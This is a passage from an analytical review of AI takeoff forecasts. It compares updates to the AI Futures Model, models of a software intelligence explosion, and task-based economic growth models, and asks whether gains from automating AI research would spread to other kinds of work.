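|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Automated coder, Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo | December 2030 | about mid-2029 |
| TED-AI, Lifland | January 2035 | about mid-2033 |

The dates for TED-AI moved by about as much as those for the automated coder. News about coding agents therefore brought forward the year in which the authors expect AI to match the best mechanical engineers, although they reported no new evidence about mechanical engineering. This happened because the model puts general skill at a fixed distance beyond research skill. That assumption would be wrong if AI companies had made their systems better at coding by concentrating on it.

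In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, reduced the model's reliance on time horizons and added two other ways of estimating when the automated coder arrives. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was about 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The amount above 1 would need to double a little over four times, which takes about 21 months and gives spring 2028. His starting estimate of 2 is uncertain. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

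The other method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Much of that revenue comes from customers outside the AI industry, so this is the first time the main model has used evidence about other kinds of work. The authors use this method only to date full coding automation, but in principle they could also use it to date TED-AI, which would provide a check on the number of jumps.

Takeoff became somewhat slower in the August version because the model began to include the time needed to train a new system before better algorithms could improve the company's AI. Halstead also limited the time from the automated coder to TED-AI by hand. The maximum is two years in a quarter of his simulations, five years in another quarter, and ten years in another, with no maximum in the rest. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for delays the model might have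 missed.

Lifland also raised his estimates for research taste after seeing early results that P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests it, had not yet published. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was level with "expert humans" on research tasks whose answers testers can check. The next table compares the authors' settings. Its last two columns start from Lifland's December figures and assume that everyone uses a β of 0.315.

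| Settings | How fast taste improves | Best researcher compared with median | Effective compute per jump | Each doubling of taste, if only taste improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 200-fold | 20% slower than the last |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 120-fold | 7% slower |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 60-fold | 8% faster |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 times | 40-fold | 11% faster |

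Lifland's and Kokotajlo's estimates of how fast taste improves differ by less than a factor of 1.5, but that is enough for the loop to slow under one estimate and accelerate under the other. The difference also changes the breadth gap, since a jump takes three times as much effective compute under Lifland's estimate as under Kokotajlo's. A reader of the August update pointed out that their dates for TED-AI had not moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's was by then less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

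The August forecasts are also explicitly conditional on AI companies going as fast as is technically feasible, which the group had left unclear before. If a government slowed AI development, the dates would be later, but that would not show that the model was wrong.

The August update says the website now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, instead of effective compute because the idea of training compute as "a single scalar that determines capability" seems "increasingly fraught". Inside the simulation, though, the index is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, and every milestone from the automated coder to ASI is still a point on that one line.

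## What do models of a software intelligence explosion measure?

Models of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI on a fixed stock of chips, measure how fast software improves once AI does all the research. They have no equivalent of the AI Futures Model's milestone for AI that can do almost any remote job. The modellers instead convert the software improvement into years of ordinary AI progress, and any conclusions they draw about medicine, law or engineering depend on that conversion.

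### The growth equation

These models build on an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

growth rate of *S* = *a* × *E*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. *E* is research effort and *a* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort at any moment. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, as in the AI Futures Model.

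When AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort then grows in proportion to *S*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *S* = *a* × *S*^(λ − β)

The ratio λ/β is *r*, so progress accelerates when λ is larger than β.

Software progress can accelerate slowly even when *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use median values of 0.3 for λ and 0.25 for β, which gives an *r* of 1.2. Their λ would be 0.6, but they halve it because they think chips contribute as much to research as researchers do. With these values, each doubling of software adds enough AI researchers to speed up progress by 23%, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which slows progress by 16%, so progress ends up about 3.5% faster. At that rate, software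 would have to double about 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before progress was twice as fast.

In the median case, most of the speedup comes when automated researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. They also lower *r* a little with every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software can't improve further. From a starting value of 1.2, *r* soon falls below 1 and progress begins to slow.

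### How well does anyone know *r*?

Nobody can measure *r* for automated AI researchers yet, so modellers estimate it from research that people have done. Epoch AI's best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test every proposed change and record the gain. The Stockfish data imply an *r* of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical software, Epoch AI's median estimates are above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1, and each is based on a single average growth rate. Chan and colleagues cite later estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress.

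Davidson and Houlden start from image recognition and make a series of adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Companies can use efficiency gains to train more capable AI as well as to run more copies | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and software tools improve AI after its main training | 4 |
| Researchers would no longer get more chips for experiments every year | 3 |
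| Researchers would no longer find the easy improvements that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| By about 2030, software will be closer to its limits and harder to improve | 1.2 |

They then allow for an error of a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, so about 60% of it lies above 1, which gives their 60% chance that progress at first accelerates. The estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for more capable AI, which they base on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that adjustment, *r* would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

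Most of this evidence concerns one kind of task at a time. Years of research on Stockfish made it much better at chess and at nothing else. Rates of improvement also differ a lot between tasks. Forethought cites OpenAI measurements in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition but every 4 months for Go, though the Go measurement covered a shorter period. Close to half of all families of computer algorithms barely improved over several decades. A high *r* in one kind of software is therefore weak evidence of a high *r* in another, and modellers need a separate reason to think that automated researchers would improve AI at everything.

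### How efficiency gains become years of progress

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become six to sixteen orders of magnitude more efficient after AI automates AI research. They assume that training the automated researchers takes about 10²⁸ operations, and that a person's brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. This suggests that AI training could become about four orders of magnitude more efficient before it matches human learning, and they widen this estimate to between two and six. They then guess that human learning is four to ten orders of magnitude less efficient than the best possible learning.

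They convert this to years using the recent growth rate of effective compute for training AI, which is about tenfold a year. At that rate, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

This conversion relies on the spillover assumption. A recent year of AI progress includes everything AI got better at that year, from coding to conversation. More chips and better algorithms caused much of the improvement, but those years also brought new training data, new products and paying customers who showed companies where their systems failed. Davidson and Houlden treat a tenfold efficiency gain made by automated researchers inside one company as equivalent to the same general improvement. They explicitly state part of this assumption, that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years.

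There is a good argument that a better way of training a language model can help with all the tasks it does, because one system does them all. Forethought points out that GPT-3 was basically a larger version of GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation, translate, write poems and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. If a more efficient algorithm has the same effect as a larger training run, its benefits should be similarly broad.

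But GPT-3 was also trained on much more text, and companies are running short of it. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Davidson and Houlden count data as part of software, so in their model automated researchers improve data just as they improve algorithms. They say this may be too optimistic, because companies might have to use a lot of computing power to generate good data, which they didn't have to do before.

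The concession matters because data supplies much of the room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people, and three of them concern data: more data, more relevant data and better data. These three account for about two of the four orders of magnitude in their low estimate and more than eight of the fourteen in their high one. They then cut the high estimate to ten. AI may have much less room to improve at jobs that leave few records.

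One of the gains comes partly from learning fewer things. Davidson and Houlden note that human experts in machine learning spend much of their lives on poetry, history and other subjects that don't help with AI research. An AI that skipped those subjects would become a better researcher for the same computing power, but it would know less about everything else. They still count this as general AI progress in their conversion.

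They also list as a limitation that they represent AI's capabilities as a single number, which corresponds to how good it is at AI research. A discovery that made AI a far better doctor but no better at research would therefore not count. Yet they conclude that an explosion starting from systems equal to top experts in AI research would end with systems that are significantly superhuman in "many broad domains".

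Their most concrete description of the outcome is narrower and covers only AI researchers, not doctors or engineers. They suggest that six years of progress might turn 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts into 30 million superintelligent ones that think four times as fast as before.

Their website lets users approximate a test of spillover. The simulation tracks only software, and they assume that software has caused half of recent AI progress, so they count six years of software progress as three years of overall AI progress. Users can change that share. Someone who thinks that gains made by automated researchers count half as much outside AI research could lower it to a quarter, and six years of software progress would then count as only a year and a half at other tasks. Changing the share doesn't affect the simulated feedback loop.

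With the share at one half, Davidson and Houlden find a 57% chance that the explosion compresses at least three years of progress into one year, and an 18% chance that it compresses at least ten. They very roughly estimate that the superintelligent researcher in *AI 2027* is six years of progress beyond their automated researchers, and that superintelligence at every cognitive task is perhaps four years beyond that. An explosion that stopped after three years' worth of progress would fall well short of both, so limits on its size also limit the range of tasks it could enable AI to do.

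### Would chips stop it early?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines Erdil and Barnett's objection that automated researchers would run short of chips for experiments. It uses the same kind of formula as the Full Takeoff Model, in which ρ controls how much a scarce input limits total output. If ρ is below zero, research on a fixed stock of chips has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers are added and however clever they are. When researchers and chips have equal weight, the maximum is 2^(−1/ρ) times the current pace, or about 30 times for an illustrative ρ of −0.2.

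Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum between 2 and 100 times the current pace. Davidson and Houlden set ρ at zero, so their model has no maximum. With a thousand times as much research labour, the formula gives a speedup of about 32 if ρ is zero and about 10 if it is −0.2. Forethought considers a difference of this size unimportant in the early stages, but with a hundred thousand times as much labour, the speedups are about 316 and 20.

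Forethought doubts that estimates from other industries apply here. Economists usually measure ρ where the ratio of workers to equipment changes by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. Their data include firms that hired more workers, but not firms whose workers became much smarter or began to think 30 times as fast. Estimates of ρ also move closer to zero over longer periods, as firms find new ways to use extra labour, and a company full of fast AI researchers might make such changes in weeks.

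The supply of experiments isn't fixed either, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Sceptics reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are really informative, and that those would remain scarce. Forethought answers that progress in algorithms did not slow down over the past ten years, even though such experiments became scarcer as the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This is a strong reply, although the number of human researchers also grew quickly in those years, which may have hidden the effect of the scarcity.

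Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at it.

Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that software raises effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more chips. It expects companies to choose whichever route to better AI depends least on chips, such as small experiments or better software around existing models. That would help the explosion continue but might also make it narrower, because the improvements that are easiest to test on a company's own computers may not be the ones that would make AI a better surgeon or diplomat.

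### Can a million researchers work at once?

In the growth equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether a company has a thousand of them or a billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible. His example is doubling a robot factory's productivity. Engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds, so no number of engineers could finish in ten minutes with today's tools.

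Trammell, who leads economics research at Epoch AI, therefore adds another quantity, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example. Either research effort or this technology limits progress at any moment, depending on which is scarcer. He distinguishes three cases:

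- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The usual models are then right about the explosion.
- It improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technology that the researchers are working on. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth. Automating research may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

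In Trammell's model, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed chips, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. Forecasters would also need to know how quickly people or AI can improve parallelization technology, which almost nobody has studied. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

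He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and gives several reasons the limit may be loose. Copies of one AI start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so automation could cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. Individual AIs could also become smarter or develop better research taste, which doesn't depend on the number of copies. But copies of one AI have similar biases, and he thinks a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did together.

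Another reply is that automated researchers could also think faster. By Davidson and Houlden's simple calculation, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while having each of them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Trammell's argument applies mainly to the smaller effect, which comes from adding researchers. But faster thinkers still have to wait for experiments in which each computation depends on the one before.

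The same problem applies to training. Ord argues that growth can run away towards infinity only if the time from one generation of AI to the next rapidly approaches zero. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although companies can improve a finished model repeatedly without retraining it. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which companies use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, and the results barely changed.

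### What the September 2026 paper adds

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Chan's co-authors include Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They judge that a software intelligence explosion is consistent with the existing evidence. They say the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one, but newer systems are probably getting close.

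Models of a software intelligence explosion use evidence about AI research. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at a running cost similar to today's, the chips available to one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Once AI research is fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply that workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

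Papers that model a software intelligence explosion describe its possible effects on the rest of society without modelling them. For example, an explosion might bring forward medical cures by years or decades, and perhaps atom-by-atom manufacturing too.

They do not expect every field to move at the same speed. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both work with software, so AI might help them equally quickly. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. They also think the order in which abilities arrive matters, because the danger would be greater if AI learned to help with dangerous biology before companies had adequate safeguards against misuse.

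Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers, because outsiders need those figures to estimate *r*. To detect the start of an explosion, they propose tracking how much of the research AI does and how fast AI progresses, for example through gains in algorithmic efficiency. A company could report large efficiency gains without revealing whether its systems had also improved at medicine or law. They also suggest that independent evaluators could test AI systems before companies use them internally. If those tests covered skills outside AI research, they would show whether progress had spread to other fields.

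## What do economic growth models assume about the tasks AI cannot yet do?

Models of a software intelligence explosion estimate how much progress automated researchers would make, but not which jobs that progress would automate. Economic growth models instead divide production into tasks, assume that machines take over more of them over time, and calculate the effect on total output. The results depend heavily on whether machines eventually do every task. Growth can keep accelerating if they do, but if people always have to do some small share of the work, it can surge and then eventually slows down.

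### Almost all tasks, or all of them

In a task-based growth model, a firm switches a task from people to machines once machines become cheaper. These models usually set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, as the Full Takeoff Model does, so scarce tasks limit how much the others can add to output. Economists call a version of this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described in 1967 how slowly improving sectors come to limit the growth of the whole economy.

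Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the approach to AI in a 2019 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth". In their model, people and machines each have a fixed productivity at each task, and the economists set the pace of automation in advance. They found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks might prevent this. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (2024) is one of several later papers that also highlight explosive growth from automating both. Epoch AI's GATE model assumes that AI can do every task once effective compute reaches a set level.

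An example with an elasticity of one half shows how much this assumption matters. Give each task a weight *w*, so that the weights add up to 1, and a productivity *A* that starts at 1. Total output is

Y = 1 / (*w*₁/*A*₁ + *w*₂/*A*₂ + …)

If AI becomes unlimitedly productive at tasks that carry 10% of the weight, the terms for those tasks shrink to zero. The remaining terms add up to 0.9, so output rises to 1/0.9, or about 1.11 times its old level. Unlimited productivity at tasks that carry half the weight only doubles output.

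This assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the people AI replaces move to the remaining tasks, and all tasks are equally important, the gain is squared.

| Tasks at which AI is unlimitedly productive | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if replaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
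| 100% | no limit | no limit |

A twentyfold increase in output is equivalent to about 150 years of growth at 2% a year, but it happens only once. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at the last 5% of tasks, or as more people do them. If people improve by 0.5% a year, output per person takes about 140 years to double.

If AI can do every task, twice as many machines can produce twice as much, including more machines, and new ideas make each machine more productive. This argument for explosive growth assumes that AI can do every task, so a forecaster could be right that AI will do 95% of all work by some date and still be wrong to expect explosive growth to follow.

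In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones, who also proposed the research equation behind the software models, and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to today's economy. They set the elasticity at 0.3, which makes bottlenecks tighter than in the example above. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited productivity at everything software now does would raise GDP by less than 1%. They assume that cognitive work earns about a third of GDP, so unlimited productivity at all of it would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

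These figures also assume that nobody changes jobs. If the replaced workers doubled the labour available for physical work, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. That is still modest for an event that marks the start of a new era in most takeoff models, but it leaves out any effect of AI on research, the source of most of the gains in those models.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people might keep for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. These tasks resist automation for different reasons, so full cognitive automation would remove some of these bottlenecks and leave others. It would by definition include negotiating the deal, which is cognitive work, but rewiring takes skilled hands, and sport might stay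 human only because audiences prefer it.

### What past automation suggests

To predict what AI will do, Jones and Tonetti first estimated the share of tasks that machines had performed in each decade since 1950, which standard economic data do not record. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several sectors and estimate how far machines had automated each one. They call this their "heroic measurement". By the tool's estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

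Over that period, total factor productivity, which captures the output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, rose by about 1.2% a year. Jones and Tonetti infer the source of this growth by elimination. When machines take over some tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which in the model would alone have raised a measure of worker productivity by about 2.4% a year. The measure actually rose by 2.3% a year, so people hardly got better at the tasks themselves. Most of the growth must then have come from better machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

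A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

They then estimated that at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken on any task they weren't already doing in 1950. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but those tasks would have accounted for almost none of national income by 2023. This is the best historical evidence in these models that improving at a fixed set of tasks does little for growth, and it applies directly to an AI that improves only at AI research.

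The percentages are less certain than they look. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The 87% falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1. If the elasticity is 0.5, it rises to 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen without further automation. The paper is a draft marked "Preliminary — the numbers may change".

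The evidence better supports an elasticity of substitution between tasks well below 1. One review puts the average estimate of the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and other studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Some researchers argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because the capital-labour estimates also include firms replacing labour by automating new tasks. They also point to computers, whose share of income in private business rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to about 3%, although computing power kept growing enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown.

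### Fifty years of slow acceleration

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of GDP pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines more productive. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Ideas also get harder to find as they accumulate.

They measure the strength of this loop with one number, Φ (phi). It gives the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when output rises by 1%, after the extra output has paid for more research. With their main parameters, it works out at roughly

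Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.56 × θ)

The third is the long-run effect of research spending on ideas, and 0.5 is the effect of ideas on people's productivity. θ is the effect of ideas on machines' productivity, and its weight of 0.56 combines machines' share of income with the extra investment that higher output allows. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if Φ is above 1.

One paper compares two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the pattern of automation in private business since 1950. In the second, machines in every sector improve as fast as they have in making computers and electronics, one of the fastest-automating sectors.

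| | AI continues the historical pattern | The whole economy resembles the computer sector |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| θ | 4.13 | 9.96 |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | growth explodes, but only after about 2100 | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
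| If people always do some essential tasks | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

They also simulate an intermediate case, in which the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, but it rises so slowly that income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. In the computer setting, growth explodes even in this case.

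In the historical setting, growth is the same for about 75 years whether or not people keep a few tasks permanently. The last tasks have a large effect in the long run, but in that setting they have little effect this century because they don't slow the economy until automation gets close to them. In the computer setting, the difference appears within decades.

If the effect of ideas on machines were less than 10% stronger, Φ would rise from 0.95 to above the threshold, and growth would eventually explode in the historical setting too. The timing would barely change, though, because a loop just above the threshold accelerates very slowly. Bottlenecks delay the explosion even in the computer setting. It comes about 40 years after the start in the simulation, compared with about 23 years in a simple approximation without bottlenecks.

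The slow start comes partly from the data that Jones and Tonetti chose. In the historical setting, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and in the computer setting about 4%. If AI instead took over half of the remaining tasks in three years, the rate would be about 23% a year, nearly six times the rate in the computer setting. Takeoff forecasters expect something like that for cognitive work. The simulation is based on 70 years of automation by tractors, assembly lines and office software, so it can't show whether they're right, but it does show how much faster than in the past they expect automation to be.

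Jones and Tonetti's model also can't represent a breadth gap. It treats research as something the economy buys with ordinary output, so machines take over research and everything else on the same schedule. Changing the model's parameter values can't make AI companies automate their own work first. GATE has the same limitation for much the same reason.

### Bottlenecks inside research

Research has bottlenecks too, so automating part of it may speed it up less than expected. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that spends a fixed budget on people and machines. Some tasks need people, and machines can do the others. Machines here include AI, microscopes, particle accelerators and any other equipment researchers use. In the model, progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and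 how much the bottleneck tasks limit the rest.

The strength of the bottlenecks depends on a parameter that is also called θ but is unrelated to the one above. It works like ρ in the Full Takeoff Model. Benjamin Jones uses a value of −1, which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated for the median field in a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. This value corresponds to an elasticity of one half, and it is also implied by Amdahl's law, which Steve Newman used to argue against the multipliers in *AI 2027*. But Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it by comparing teams of different people, so it may not describe what happens when a team adds much better machines.

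Machines now account for roughly a third of research spending. Benjamin Jones calculates that if they became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. With the same spending share and the same elasticity of substitution between tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give 1.5 times. Benjamin Jones's figure is higher because he lets the laboratory move its budget to the tasks that still need people. His approach would give a speedup of 1.44 times if AI could do only half of the machines' current tasks and the rest needed physical instruments.

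AI helps much more by taking over more tasks than by doing the same tasks better. Jones uses a tenfold speedup as the threshold for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He assumes that people now do half of all research tasks, and finds that AI must take over about half of the research tasks people do before a tenfold speedup is possible, however well it performs.

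| Share of people's current research tasks that machines take over | How much more productive machines must be for a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|
| About 50% | infinitely |
| 60% | about 100 times |
| 80% | about 10 times |

At 90%, infinitely productive machines could make research 225 times as fast. Automation alone isn't enough either. If machines took over every human task but were no better at the new tasks than at their current ones, research would be only 2.25 times as fast, because the laboratory would be replacing people with machines that do the work only somewhat more cheaply.

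Jones uses economics, his own field, to argue that bottlenecks are tight. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't progressed anywhere near that much faster. Telescopes and microscopes improve on human senses just as much. The comparison is fair for single tools, but it is weaker evidence about AI that keeps taking over new tasks, which is the more important change in his model.

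He expects the bottlenecks to differ between fields. Superintelligent AI could speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all of the work in those fields is thinking. It might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly, because they depend on experiments. This could create a breadth gap even without differences in the AI's skills, since an AI that was equally good at thinking about software and about drugs would still improve software much sooner.

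The AI could then run into what Jones calls a "double bottleneck", in which the slowest research tasks hold back progress within each field and the fields that improve slowly hold back growth across the economy. Overall growth would speed up tenfold only if AI overcame the bottlenecks in a large share of research fields. He notes that much smaller changes would still matter, since raising long-run productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times as rich in 150 years.

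### When progress in one field speeds up another

Benjamin Jones studies one laboratory at a time and takes the prices it pays as given. Other economists model how faster progress in one field helps the others, which could ease his second bottleneck. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this rise in growth but might not cause it alone.

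Some forecasters make the spillover assumption in its strongest form and expect automated AI research to lead to the automation of all other tasks. The slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) open with a quotation claiming that automating AI research is "enough" and predicting that automated AI engineers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything".

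*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another. Better technology in one sector speeds up research in others (a technological feedback loop), and higher output pays for more research (an economic feedback loop). In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

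A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the links matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software speeds up software research enough to bring a further 0.8% improvement. Each round is smaller than the last, so the improvements level off at a total of 5%. Now suppose the original 1% also makes AI better at chip research, which improves chips by 0.5%, and that this brings another 0.25% improvement in software. The original 1% now leads to a further 1.05%, and each round is larger than the last. Neither route alone reaches the threshold of 1 needed for growth to sustain itself, but together they exceed it.

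The route through chips works only if better software makes AI better at chip research. If the software gains were narrow and improved chips by only 0.2%, that route would add 0.1%, bringing the total to 0.9%, and progress would fade out. Spillover can therefore determine whether an explosion happens, as well as how much of the economy it reaches. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, a wider breadth gap only delays the later stages.

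In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where the model's growth rate goes to infinity. This seems at first to make a wide breadth gap almost irrelevant, because AI would need only 5% of the skills that other sectors use.

But such a small share can have a large effect only if other tasks can make up for the ones AI can't do. When the elasticity of substitution is 1, unlimited productivity at a single task raises output without limit. When it is one half, as in the example at the start, unlimited productivity at 5% of tasks raises output by about 5%, or 11% if people move to other tasks. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". With bottlenecks, then,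 the result requires automation to keep advancing through the remaining tasks. A forecaster who relies on the six-year figure needs a reason to expect that, and growth in software efficiency is not one.

The quotation in the slides suggests a plausible reason: companies could direct their automated researchers at whatever still needs people. Like Kokotajlo's similar argument, this is weaker for work that nobody has recorded. Benjamin Jones's point that some research has to wait for experiments also counts against it.

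### Narrow and broad capabilities

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction between narrow and broad skill into a growth model of AI. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to improve AI. In the model, AI can get better at benchmarks for AI research and development without getting better at a wider range of economically valuable work.

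A network of arrows represents each version of the model. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity before it rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. As an illustration, if AI that is 1% more capable makes algorithms improve 0.5% faster, and each 1% of faster improvement eventually makes AI 1.2% more capable, the loop's strength would be 0.6. Raising any elasticity strengthens the loop, and one low elasticity can keep it weak.

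Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. This broadly agrees with what Chan and colleagues published the same month.

In a July note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's co-authors, explain what the paper can and can't support. They describe its parameter estimates as a first draft and "very loose". The most uncertain link is how much faster algorithms improve when AI becomes more capable. Surveys and trials disagree even about how much AI now helps programmers, so it isn't surprising that its effect on algorithms is harder to estimate.

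The paper lists several ways in which an acceleration might begin and then fizzle out. AI companies could run short of data, or of computing power for training AI, running it or doing experiments. AI could also gain skills that are useful only for research and development, or only for improving algorithms. According to the paper, the evidence for any of these is not overwhelming, so a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

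If AI gained skills that were useful only for research, the feedback loop through the wider economy would weaken most. In that loop, customers pay AI companies for work they need done, and the revenue pays for chips to build the next system. Systems that improved only at AI research would bring in little extra revenue from other industries, so a company would have to rely on the chips it already had or on investors willing to wait.

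## How do forecasts get from cognitive work to factories and strategic power?

Most takeoff models end at a cognitive milestone and don't cover physical production. Kokotajlo and Lifland define artificial superintelligence by cognitive tasks alone, the AI Futures Model uses remote jobs as its test for TED-AI, and Davidson's model ends when AI can do everything the human brain does. An AI could reach all three end points without being able to do any physical task. Forecasters who predict robot factories or military dominance therefore need a separate argument about the physical world, which they mostly make in prose, outside their models.

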